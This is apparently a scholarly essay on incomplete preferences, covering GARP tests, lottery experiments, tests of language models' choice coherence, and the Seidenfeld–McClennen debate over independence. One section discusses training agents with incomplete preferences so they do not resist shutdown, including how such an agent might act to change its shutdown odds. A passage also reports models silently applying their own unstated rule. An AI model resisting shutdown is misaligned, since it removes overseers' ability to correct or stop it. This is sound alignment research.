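The first test checks for ordering, which combines completeness and transitivity. An undecided person can get a low score on it, though a low score does not by itself show that preferences are incomplete. Suppose the coin again decides between two securities, and a subject's permissible utility functions range from extremely cautious to indifferent to risk. With 30 to spend at prices (1, 2), she follows a cautious function and buys (10, 10). With 54 to spend at prices (2, 3), she follows the function that ignores risk and buys (27, 0).

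The second bundle would have cost 27 at the first prices, and the first would have cost 50 at the second prices. She could have afforded each bundle when she bought the other, with money to spare, so her purchases violate GARP and her index is about 0.93. Neither purchase violates dominance. On Levi's theory, she has done nothing wrong, because each bundle was best under a permissible function. But someone with complete preferences would leave the same record if she became more willing to take risks between rounds or clicked in the wrong place.

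An undecided person can also get a perfect score. If the same subject followed the most cautious utility function whenever she was undecided, her purchases would fit that single function and the index would be 1.

Using three securities makes it possible to test whether circular preferences explain GARP violations. Some theories, such as regret theory, allow preferences that are complete but circular. People with such preferences could violate GARP through a chain of three or more purchases, but no two of their purchases would conflict directly. In Dembo and colleagues' experiment, every student who violated GARP had at least one direct conflict between two purchases, so circular preferences can't fully explain any of these students' violations. Either indecision or error could explain them.

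Indecision can't explain purchases of dominated bundles, because anyone who prefers more money would prefer the bundle that dominates. Adding dominance to the test lowered the median score by 7 points, compared with a shortfall of about 3 points for ordering alone. Some of that drop could come from purchases that are reasonable individually but conflict with each other, and Dembo and colleagues don't separate these from purchases of dominated bundles. Still, incomplete preferences could most easily explain the ordering shortfall, which is about as small as the departure from independence.

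### Repeated choices among lotteries

Dohmen and Gerasimou asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from 15 menus of two to four lotteries, and showed each menu five times. Subjects could instead answer "I'm not choosing now". If that menu then came up for payment, they had to choose from it at the end and lost 50 pence or cents.

People often answer the same question differently when it is repeated, and the usual tests count this as inconsistency. Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for indifference by merging each person's five answers to the same question, so that someone who sometimes chose one lottery and sometimes another counted as willing to choose either. After merging, 26% of subjects fitted a single complete and transitive ranking across all 75 decisions, more than half of them only because the ranking could include ties. About 17% also fitted expected utility.

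The merged answers of 63% of subjects satisfied independence. This figure comes from one pair of menus:

| Lottery | Nothing | €9 | €10 | €20 | €24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 25% | – | 30% | 45% | – |
| B2 | 25% | 40% | – | – | 35% |
| C1 | 62.5% | – | 15% | 22.5% | – |
| C2 | 62.5% | 20% | – | – | 17.5% |

C1 offers a 50% chance of playing B1 and otherwise pays nothing, and C2 does the same with B2, so anyone who prefers B1 to B2 should prefer C1 to C2. Unlike in the Allais and common-ratio problems, no option is certain, and the lotteries in each pair have the same average payoff. We therefore can't infer from the 63% how many people would avoid the Allais pattern.

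The independence test is also weak. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five answers would choose both lotteries at least once 15 times out of 16. She would appear indifferent in both menus, and so satisfy independence, about 88% of the time, which makes her more likely to pass than the average subject was. The test of a single ranking across all the menus is much harder to pass by luck. A random chooser would have to pick every lottery at least once from each of the larger menus to look indifferent throughout, which would happen less than 1% of the time.

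The separate rounds are more informative about independence, since someone choosing by coin toss would violate it half the time in any one round. In the first round, 32% of subjects violated it, compared with 25% in the last. The share whose choices in a round fitted a strict ranking rose from 34% to 57.5%, and the share whose choices fitted expected utility rose from 24% to 40%. Subjects received no feedback or new information, so many of the early inconsistencies were probably errors, or doubts that people settled with practice.

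The share of subjects who put off at least one choice stayed at 15% to 16% in every round. Dohmen and Gerasimou see this as possible evidence of lasting incompleteness, in which people never come to rank some options. But subjects put off choosing 192 times when offered C1 and C2, and only 59 times when offered B1 and B2. If incomplete preferences obey independence, as they do in Levi's theory, anyone who hasn't ranked one pair hasn't ranked the other. The difference more likely comes from the awkward probabilities and smaller average prizes in C1 and C2, which make the comparison harder and less worthwhile.

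### Choosing several options or none

Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let people select more than one option in order to separate indifference from indecision directly. His 273 subjects saw 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of £10 gift cards. One group had to select at least one pair from each menu. The other group could also select nothing, at a possible cost of 30p. Subjects lost £1.20 if they later took a pair they hadn't selected, which gave them a reason to select carefully.

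He compared each person's selections with three models:

- Utility maximisation: she has a complete ranking and selects every option that ties for best.
- Undominated choice: her ranking has gaps, and she selects every option that no other option beats.
- Dominant choice: her ranking has gaps, and she selects an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. If there is no such option, she selects nothing.

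In the last model, indifference and indecision lead to different patterns of choice. Whenever a bookshop card and a coffee card are both available, she selects both or neither if she is indifferent between them, and neither if she can't rank them.

Gerasimou scored each person by how far her choices were from a model's predictions. Choosing one of two predicted options counted as half a mistake. He accepted a model if the mistakes totalled at most five across 50 menus, and broke ties in favour of utility maximisation.

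| Best-fitting model | Had to select something (138 people) | Could select nothing (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 44% | 22% |
| Undominated choice | 12% | 5% |
| Dominant choice | 0% | 27% |
| None of the three | 44% | 45% |

These fits are unlikely to be due to luck, since the best of 10,000 simulated random choosers made the equivalent of almost 14 mistakes. Utility maximisation fitted twice as many people when they had to select something as when they were allowed to select nothing. The two groups took part at different times, so they may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that forced choice can make undecided people look as though they have complete preferences. People selected nothing in 12% of menus with two options but only 4% of menus with four, so laziness doesn't explain these choices well.

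The classification of individuals is less reliable. Gerasimou split each person's choices in half and found that, of the 74 people in the second group who fitted a model, only 15 had the same best model in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from a model with gaps in the ranking to utility maximisation, while eight moved the other way. Some people may have made up their minds during the experiment, or 25 menus may be too few to tell the models apart. The experiment shows that researchers can detect gaps in a ranking, but because it involved no risk, it does not show that such gaps cause violations of expected utility.

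### Separating error from a change of preference

Merging treats every changed answer as a sign of indifference. Psychologists who use true-and-error models treat some changes as mistakes. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, explain the method with two choices that resemble the Allais problem, each between a safer and a riskier gamble. Expected utility requires the same answer to both. The experimenter asks each question at least twice in a session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same within a session, so if she gives different answers to the same question, one must be an error.

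Suppose 10% of people choose the riskier gamble in the first problem and the safer one in the second, and another 10% do the reverse. It could be that all of them truly violate expected utility and nobody makes errors, or that nobody truly violates it and everyone gives the wrong answer about 11% of the time. One round of answers would look the same either way. If the experimenter asks both questions again, the 10% who chose "riskier, then safer" will all repeat that pattern if it reflects their true preferences. If the pattern came from independent errors, only 1% of the whole group will show it in both rounds.

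The full model allows error rates to differ between the problems and between people with different true preferences. Let p(RS) be the share of people who truly prefer the riskier gamble in the first problem and the safer one in the second, and define p(RR), p(SR) and p(SS) in the same way. In each problem, e is the chance that someone who truly prefers the riskier gamble chooses the safer one by mistake, and f is the chance of the opposite mistake. The probability of seeing "riskier, then safer" both times is

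p(RR)(1 − e₁)²e₂² + p(RS)(1 − e₁)²(1 − f₂)² + p(SR)f₁²e₂² + p(SS)f₁²(1 − f₂)².

Expected utility implies that p(RS) and p(SR) are zero. The two rounds allow 16 answer patterns, enough to estimate the error rates and still test whether the model fits.

To detect changes in preference, experimenters repeat the whole set of questions in several blocks. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, treat different answers to the same question within a block as errors but allow true preferences to change between blocks. In such experiments, some people have reversed their answers to all twenty questions between blocks. Independent errors would almost never produce this pattern, so these people had probably changed their minds about risk or about how to approach the task.

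These models attribute many apparent violations of transitivity to error. *Risky decision making* tested for cycles among gambles in which people often overlook dominance, and found that very few participants, if any, had truly intransitive preferences. Violations of dominance also became much less common over time. But a reanalysis of another experiment, described in *Testing Transitivity*, found statistically significant intransitivity in four of 11 sets of three gambles.

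True-and-error models assign everyone a true preference in every problem, so they can't represent someone who is undecided. A person who tosses a coin whenever she can't rank two gambles looks like someone with an error rate of one half. If she instead uses a fixed secondary criterion that always leads her to choose A and D, the model will classify her as having true preferences that violate expected utility.

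## Testing the choices of language models

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without tiring or remembering its earlier answers, and researchers can sometimes read the exact probability of each answer. This avoids several problems with experiments on people. But most tests of language models still force a choice, so they rest on the assumption that a choice reveals a preference.

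### From answers to utilities

Researchers usually describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and tell the model to reply with one letter. They present the outcomes in both orders because many models favour a particular position or letter. They then estimate how often the model picks each outcome, either by repeating the question and counting the answers or by reading the probability the model assigns to each letter. The second method works because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token.

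The last step is to fit a utility to each outcome. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, whose *Utility Engineering* (2025) prompted many of the later studies, used a Thurstonian model. The utility of outcome i varies from one answer to the next around an average μᵢ, with a spread of σᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model picks i 76% of the time.

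Like Aumann's utility function, the fit ranks every pair of outcomes, even where the model has no preference between them.

### When a model always picks the first option

Suppose a model picks X when X comes first and Y when Y comes first. It may have a bias towards the first position that drowns out any preference. It may be indifferent and use position to break the tie. Or it may not have ranked X and Y, and use position because it has to pick something. In all three cases, each outcome wins half the time, and the fitted utilities come out equal. Three further questions can separate the explanations:

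| Question, asked in both orders | Position bias | Indifference | Missing preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, or a slightly better version of X | First option | Better version | Better version |
| A slightly better version of X, or Y | First option | Better version of X | First option |
| X or Y, with "equal" and "can't rank" as extra answers | Depends on the order of the answers | "Equal" | "Can't rank" |

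The middle row is the small-improvement test. This test isn't enough for language models, because a bias towards the first position can also outweigh a small improvement. The top row reveals this bias, since an undecided agent still prefers the better version of X to X.

Such biases are common. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias, and GPT-4o had little or none. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models to choose between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds. One version of OLMo 3 7B largely followed the order of the options, which made it seem indifferent between the urns.

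Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the bias by offering twelve models pairs of identical investment portfolios. A model without a bias would give each label half the probability. Nine of the twelve gave one label more than 95% on average.

To correct for this, they use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose being listed first adds 2 to an option's log-odds, and the model's preference for X over Y adds 0.5 to X's. The log-odds are then 2.5 in favour of X when X comes first, and 1.5 in favour of Y when Y comes first. Half the difference is 0.5, the strength of the preference. Researchers who record only the most likely answer would see a tie, because the model picks each option once.

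Judging by Buchanan and Foster's own estimates, the bias seems to matter for some models, although they consider it harmless because it makes no difference which of two identical portfolios a model picks. Ministral 3 8B favoured one of two identical portfolios by odds of about 22 to 1, or 3.1 in log-odds, while an extra percentage point of expected return added only 0.098. By a rough calculation, the other portfolio would need an expected return about 30 percentage points higher to overcome the bias, and all the returns in the experiment were between 2% and 18%.

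### What "completeness" measures

Because a forced answer guarantees a choice, researchers who report a completeness score for a language model are measuring something other than the axiom.

Buchanan and Foster define completeness as the probability that the model's next token is one of the valid labels. Ten of their twelve models scored above 0.96. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. A model that gave the labels A and B a 50% chance each on every question would score 1, even if it had no preferences.

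Tak and colleagues came closer to testing the completeness axiom itself. They asked each question in both orders and allowed the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent". They counted a model as violating completeness if its answer depended on the order or if it replied with something like "incomparable". But this criterion counts position bias and missing preferences as the same failure, and an undecided model that always followed a fixed rule would pass.

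The instructions didn't offer "can't compare" as an answer, so an undecided model might well choose "Indifferent". In one transcript, Qwen3 8B was offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow. It went back and forth, remarked that "without knowing the interest rate, it's hard to determine", and answered "Indifferent". The same reasoning would apply if tomorrow's payment were $106, but an agent that was really indifferent between the original options would prefer the $106. In another transcript, the model reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" between $20 and $30 because it can't receive money, but then chose the $30.

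To test independence, Tak and colleagues told models to maximise their monetary gain. One question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. An agent that maximises average winnings satisfies independence automatically, so this mostly tests whether the model can follow the instruction and do the arithmetic. Models did better when they could reason before answering, as one would expect on such a test. Reasoning helped across model families, and also on questions about money and morality that didn't tell models to maximise their gain.

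Even without the instruction, Qwen3 4B with reasoning came close to choosing between simple gambles by their average winnings. If it did the same in the Allais problem, it would choose B over A, since B is worth $1.39 million on average and A is worth $1 million. It would also choose D, worth $500,000 on average, over C, worth $110,000. These choices would fit expected utility even though the model had not weighed how good $1 million is compared with $5 million.

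The same model strongly favoured urns with known odds, which looks like Ellsberg's pattern. But the winning colour was always red, so a model that assigned red a slightly lower probability in the unknown urn would make the same choice. To show a violation, the experiment would also need to include bets on the other colour.

Buchanan and Foster's remaining tests measure how consistent the models' choices are. After they corrected for position, all twelve models ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above the alternative. On transitivity, where random choice would score about 0.5, eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

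The models did much worse on irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, and checked whether this changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If Levi's undecided agent were risk-averse, it wouldn't behave like this, because a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk is never E-admissible and so can't affect the choice between the others.

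The scores also exaggerate the differences between models, because the same change in utility shifts the odds more in a model that chooses more decisively. If we convert the shifts into expected return using Buchanan and Foster's estimates, the extra portfolio moved Gemma's comparison by roughly 2 percentage points and Llama's by roughly 4, so Llama was less consistent on this measure.

### One ranking or several

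Moral choices are a harder test, because the model can't settle them by arithmetic. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of short descriptions, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's answers. The models were asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, which makes 21 pairs. Each pair was tested at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probabilities of the two answers.

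In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fit a single ranking of the principles, meaning that in every pair it had at least a 50% chance of picking the higher-ranked violation as worse. Random answers to 21 pairs would form a ranking only about 0.24% of the time. But only 8 sets met a 90% threshold in every pair, and GPT-5.2 produced 6 of those.

Reversing the order of the two descriptions also changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast went from ranking physical harm as the worst violation to ranking it second from last, and nearly reversed the rest of the list. Position bias could cause such a reversal even if each set of answers is transitive. If the questions always list the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first description will appear to rank them in that order, and reversing the descriptions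 will reverse the ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. They call this an artefact, because for three of these models the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. That may be too harsh, because if position adds a constant bias, averaging over both orders removes it and could reveal a ranking that neither order shows clearly. Researchers could check this by testing whether the average ranking predicts the model's answers to new descriptions.

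A model could also switch between several rankings. If it used the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y equally often, it would pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X each two-thirds of the time, even though every ranking is transitive. An undecided agent that followed a different permissible utility function each time would behave like this, and so would an agent that kept changing its mind. Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any such mixture of rankings.

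*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), is more favourable to this idea. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. They suggest that models learn conflicting values from the many people who wrote their training text.

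But the models also needed several rankings for questions of fact. On a measure of how many rankings a model effectively used, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 4.1 for half-lives and OLMo 3 7B scored 4.9 for city populations. Ignorance can explain disagreement about a city's population, but conflicting values can't. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for each factual task and one for the moral dilemmas, but about three for jokes, which is better evidence of plural tastes. However, each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, so some of the rankings may reflect how the questions were worded or ordered.

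Chawla and colleagues also claim that no single ranking with random noise can explain the choices. Their test requires that if a language model usually picks X over Y and Y over Z, it picks X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A single ranking passes this test if every item has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues' model allows the noise to differ. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The language model then picks X over Y 63% of the time, Y over Z 92% of the time, and X over Z 74% of the time. Because 74% is less than 92%, it fails the test even though it has a single stable ranking.

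Unequal noise can't explain every violation. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In the Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher average utility is chosen more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle however much the noise varies.

### Scale and reasoning

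Mazeika and colleagues argued that preferences become more coherent as models get larger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by varying the outcomes from that study. For each of 100 outcomes, they used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions, making a ladder with seven rungs. They asked models to choose between every rung and each of 30 fixed alternatives, repeating each question 20 times. For each pairing of a ladder with an alternative, a model passed if it never chose the outcome less often as the outcome got better. The table shows how often three models from the GPT-5.4 family passed.

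| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest did worse than the middle one. Results from three models in one family can't rule out a broader trend, but they show that a larger model isn't always more coherent. A high score doesn't always require a large or recent model, either. The economist Isaiah Andrews reports in *Revealed Rationality* that GPT-3.5 had average efficiency scores above 0.997 in a 2023 experiment, though it faced only a limited number of simple budgets.

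If a model chooses A over B and an improved A over A, but B over the improved A, Ajayi and colleagues call its preferences intransitive. This doesn't follow if the model hasn't ranked A and B. The test is also strict. An agent that tossed a coin for every answer on three neighbouring rungs, but answered consistently on the others, would fail about three times in four.

Looking at where the failures occur could make the results more informative. If a model hasn't ranked an outcome against an alternative, its erratic choices should fall within one stretch of the ladder, and it should consistently choose the alternative below that stretch and the outcome above it. Failures scattered along the whole ladder would suggest error.

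It is also unclear whether a model's reasoning reveals a preference it already had or produces a new one. A model that reasons before answering may adopt a rule, such as picking the option that helps the most people, and apply it to every choice. Its preferences would then look complete, as would those of a person who always settles hard choices by the same secondary criterion.

A ranking may also hold only in one setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences between countries shift with the deployment context. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, since it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree.

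### Letting the model decline

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing one of two options. The models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 dilemmas where each action served different values.

In the abstract comparisons, between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. Many models also avoided choosing in the dilemmas. Versions of one Mistral model gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, while Llama models mostly chose an option.

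Letting models answer the abstract questions neutrally helped to predict their choices in the dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between its two rankings of the values was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions neutrally and the researchers ranked the values using only its decisive answers. This suggests that many of its forced answers to the abstract questions had been close to arbitrary. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive choices remained to form a reliable ranking.

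These figures don't measure how incomplete the models' preferences are. Someone with complete preferences could reasonably say that the choice between truthfulness and privacy depends on the case. The dilemmas describe specific cases, but developers may have trained their models to avoid taking sides on moral questions. A better test would include the same checks used with people, such as obvious choices and identical options.

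Such checks matter because a model may misuse the extra answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models about preferences described in the prompt, so each question had a known answer. Sometimes the description implied that someone preferred one item to another, and sometimes it left the pair unranked. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unranked pairs, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer when the description settled the question.

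The models also applied a rule of their own when the description didn't settle which of two bundles of items was better. All four almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. If they treat their own choices in the same way, an unstated rule could make missing preferences look like firm ones.

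### Whether fitted utilities guide behaviour

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for preferences outside choice questions. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas, including which countries' people to save and which policies to adopt. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy for any fit was 0.889.

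A model could have this accuracy and still lack some preferences. If it answered one pair in nine by coin toss and the utilities predicted the rest perfectly, the accuracy would be about 0.944. Errors in close calls would also lower the accuracy, so the figure alone doesn't show how many pairs the model had ranked.

Zhou and Ackerman then told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing which outcome had been promised for each. The researchers also tested whether ordinary instructions could improve the work. The seven models and four tasks made 28 combinations.

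| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models did better work when asked to, but promising them an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

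The models may not have taken the sponsor's promise seriously, but they didn't completely ignore it. When the sponsor promised something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman picked these harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so trained reluctance could explain the drop. A fitted utility can therefore summarize a model's answers to choice questions well without describing anything the model works towards.

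### Agents trained to lack a preference

Andrews suggests in *Revealed Rationality* that developers could penalise violations of the axioms during training. The penalty disappears once some utility function fits all the choices, so it would reward a model for ranking options it had left unranked, even if it ranked them arbitrarily.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences. They would have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because an indifferent agent would prefer the later shutdown if it came with slightly more of anything the agent wanted.

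*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the condition that the agent has a preference between two histories only if they have the same length. When the lengths differ, it should choose at random. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to do this with a reward called DReST, which shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length.

A simplified version shows how it works. An agent plays two rounds of a game and can't remember the first round during the second. In each round it chooses a short or a long game, and earns 1 if it collects every coin available in a game of that length. In the second round it earns only 0.9 if it repeats its earlier choice of length. If it chooses the long game with probability p, its expected total is

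2 − 0.1 × [p² + (1 − p)²],

which is highest when p is one half. The number of coins doesn't appear in the formula, so adding coins to the long game doesn't make the agent choose it more often. But within each game, the agent still does best by collecting every coin.

Cullen and colleagues tested their agents in gridworlds, simple games played on a grid of squares. The agents learned to choose among the available lengths with nearly equal probability and performed almost as well as possible for whichever length they chose.

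We would expect an agent that lacks a preference between two lengths to keep choosing randomly when one offers extra coins, but an agent with a complete preference for even odds could do the same. The reward in the example is higher for randomising than for always choosing one length, so the agent resembles a person who enjoys tossing a coin. The difference matters for shutdown because, if someone made an early shutdown much more likely, an agent that preferred even odds might act to restore them, while an agent with no preference about length would have no reason to interfere. Researchers could test for a preference for even odds by letting agents give up a few coins to change them.

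## Whether incompleteness is easier to defend than violating independence

An undecided person who chooses A and D in the Allais problem has done nothing wrong only if it is reasonable to leave options unranked. Most arguments about whether it is reasonable involve sequences of choices, because a flaw in someone's preferences that does no harm in a single choice may leave her worse off after several.

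In 1988, the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published a debate on this question. Seidenfeld argued that giving up independence makes an agent incoherent in sequential choices, while Levi's way of giving up ordering doesn't. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, neither commentator agreed. The philosopher Edward McClennen wanted to give up independence and keep ordering, and the economist Peter Hammond wanted to keep both.

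### Planning ahead without independence

Let X be $1 million for sure and Y be a 10/11 chance of $5 million. An 11% chance of X is equivalent to C, and an 11% chance of Y is equivalent to D. An agent with complete preferences who prefers X to Y but D to C therefore violates independence.

Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, shows how someone who violates independence could lose money if she is short-sighted. Let C be an 11% chance of X and D an 11% chance of Y, with nothing otherwise. Suppose she can go down and get C plus $10, or go up and have an 11% chance of choosing between X and Y. She likes D best, so she goes up, planning to take Y. But if she gets to choose, she takes X. Going up has therefore given her C, which is $10 less than she would have had by going down.

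She can avoid this by starting from the last choice and working backwards. She predicts that she would take X if she went up, so going up is worth only C to her. She therefore goes down and collects the $10. But foresight can also lose her money. If going down instead gave her D minus $10, she would pay the $10 to stop herself from taking X later. An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to pay to remove one of her own options.

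### Seidenfeld's argument

Seidenfeld's objection applies even to an agent with foresight. Rabinowicz illustrates it with a decision tree like this one:

```
Go up
  ├─ 11%: choose X ($1M for sure) or Y (10/11 chance of $5M)
  └─ 89%: nothing

Go down
  ├─ 11%: choose Y minus $10, or just lose $10
  └─ 89%: lose $10
```

1. If she goes up and gets to choose, she will take X. Going up is therefore worth C to her.
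2. If she goes down and gets to choose, she will take Y minus $10. Going down is therefore worth D minus $10.
3. She prefers D to C by more than $10, so she goes down.
4. Now replace Y in the lower branch with a sum of money that she finds exactly as good. She prefers a sure million to Y, so the sum is less than a million, say $650,000.
5. Going down now gives her an 11% chance of $650,000, minus $10. This is clearly worse than an 11% chance of $1 million, so she goes up.

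The swap replaced one thing with another she considers equally good, yet it reversed her first move. Seidenfeld thinks such a swap should not change a coherent agent's view of a plan. He blames the reversal on her violation of independence, not on her foresight.

Levi's agent passes this test, at least at the first stage of his theory. Two options are equally good to her only if they tie under all her permissible utility functions, so swapping one for the other leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged, and the same plans remain E-admissible. If v runs from 0.85 to 0.95 and utility rises evenly between the prizes, she has no equally good sum to swap for Y, because Y is worth about $2.58 million to her at one end of the range and about $957,000 at the other.

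The second stage is harder to defend. Two options can tie under every utility function and still have different worst payoffs, so swapping one for the other could change which plan she picks by security. Levi could reply that such options aren't equally good to her in every respect. But the agent who violates independence could say the same about Y and $650,000, since she values them equally on their own but not as parts of a larger lottery.

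### McClennen's and Hammond's replies

In his comment *Ordering and Independence*, McClennen (1988) objected that Seidenfeld's principle begs the question, and he developed the argument in a book two years later. Someone who violates independence already prefers an 11% chance of Y to an 11% chance of $650,000, even though she considers Y and $650,000 equally good on their own. She therefore denies that swapping one for the other is harmless when chance determines what she gets. It isn't obvious why she should think the swap harmless when her own later choice determines what she gets.

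McClennen advises agents to make a plan and stick to it. A resolute agent goes up, planning to take Y, and then takes Y because that was her plan. She gets D without paying a fee. But she must turn down a guaranteed million that she would accept if she had arrived at the same choice without a plan. Rabinowicz describes this as adjusting her preferences to the plan she has chosen. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), he argues that an agent can combine the two approaches by sticking to the plans she can stick to and using foresight to avoid the rest.

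Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988) defends both axioms. His wider case for expected utility rests on the idea that only outcomes matter, so an agent with the same outcomes available should end up with the same ones, however the choices are arranged. Levi's agent can fail this test too. In the earlier example, an agent ranks P above Q, and her concern for security leads her to choose Q over R and R over P. If she can choose from all three at once, she takes R. If she can instead take P now or wait and choose between Q and R, she foresees that she would choose Q, which she ranks below P, so she takes P.

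That would be a serious fault if the order of choices were irrelevant, as Hammond assumes. But an agent who knows she won't carry out a plan can reply that the plan isn't available to her, so the order does matter.

### Choosing between equally good options

In his rejoinder, Seidenfeld (1988) started from assumptions that an opponent with foresight should accept and tried to prove that swaps are harmless. He assumed that the agent ranks all plans in one complete order, plans by working backwards, and keeps the same values throughout.

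An agent is offered three plans. Two differ only at one later choice, where she takes Y under one plan and $650,000 under the other. The third plan is clearly worse. At the later choice, she would find Y and the money equally acceptable, so Seidenfeld infers that the first two plans are acceptable from the start and the third isn't. Since she ranks all plans in one order, she must rank the first two equally. The same reasoning applies to any further swaps.

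Rabinowicz thinks the proof fails where it moves from the later choice back to the start. Suppose going up gives her an 11% chance of choosing between Y and $650,000, and going down gives her nothing. At the start, the plan to take Y gives her D, and the plan to take the money gives her an 11% chance of $650,000, which she likes less than D. If she can trust herself to follow a plan unless she has a reason to abandon it, only the plan to take Y is acceptable.

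Perhaps she can't trust herself to do that, and has to treat her later pick as a coin toss. Then she can't count on completing either plan, so neither is available and the proof still fails. Or she could value each plan by what will probably happen if she starts it. Both plans then give her a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of $650,000, so she finds both acceptable, as Seidenfeld needs. But the value of each plan now depends on what else is available. Without Y in the later choice, the plan to take the money is worth only an 11% chance of $650,000, so she no longer has the single fixed order of plans that the rest of the proof requires.

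The dispute continued for years. In *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, Seidenfeld (2000) argued that if an agent violates independence in this way and plans by working backwards, her indifference between the two options can't remain stable at every choice. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz (2000) replied by clarifying what it means for preferences to be stable.

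Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, holds that the argument depends mainly on how to model a future choice between equally good options. She finds Seidenfeld's argument much more persuasive than its critics did, though she considers how to resist it. She criticises Hammond's argument, but offers a related one based on sure losses that she thinks better achieves his aims. Seidenfeld's argument then matters mainly to people who aren't troubled by sure losses.

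Unpredictable choices are also a problem for undecided agents, and probably a bigger one. Exact ties are rare, but an undecided agent may face many choices that her preferences don't settle. Unless she has a fixed way of picking, she has to plan around choices she can't predict.

### A dominance argument against the Allais choices

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) adapts a simpler argument against giving up independence from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, one that involves no swaps between equally good options. A fair coin determines which half of the Allais problem the agent faces. If it lands heads, she chooses between A minus $10 and B, and if it lands tails, between D minus $10 and C.

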